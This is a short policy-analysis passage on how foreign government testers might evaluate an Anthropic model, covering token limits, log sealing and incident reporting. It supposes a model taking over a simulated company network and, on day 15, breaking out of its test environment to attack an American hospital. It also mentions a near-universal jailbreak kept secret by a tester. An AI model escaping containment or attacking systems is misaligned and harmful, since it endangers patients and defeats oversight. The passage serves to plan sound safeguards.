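A limit on questions would protect Anthropic against distillation but weaken the test. For example, a limit of 500 million tokens would allow five attempts on the simulated company network at the British allowance of 100 million tokens per attempt. If the model can take over the network in one attempt out of ten, testers would have a 41% chance of seeing it do so at least once in five attempts, and a 65% chance in ten.

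It is harder to ensure that testers report the flaws they find. On day 12 of testing, a Chinese tester might find a jailbreak that works on almost every request and tell only the Ministry of State Security. Anthropic could discover this by reading the test log, but then it would also see the secret test questions. The two sides could seal the log and open it only if a dispute arose, but Anthropic might not know about the jailbreak and so would have no reason to raise a dispute.

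On day 15 Anthropic's model breaks out of the Chinese test environment and attacks an American hospital's computers. At level three, Washington could investigate the same accident at home because the model and the testers would both be American, but here the attack comes from a Chinese government-backed laboratory using an American model with its safeguards off. The agreement would have to ban live internet connections during tests, give both sides the logs, and require a warning within hours, rather than the six days UK AISI took in July. VOA reports that the two governments' incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. It would have to be working before a test like this began.
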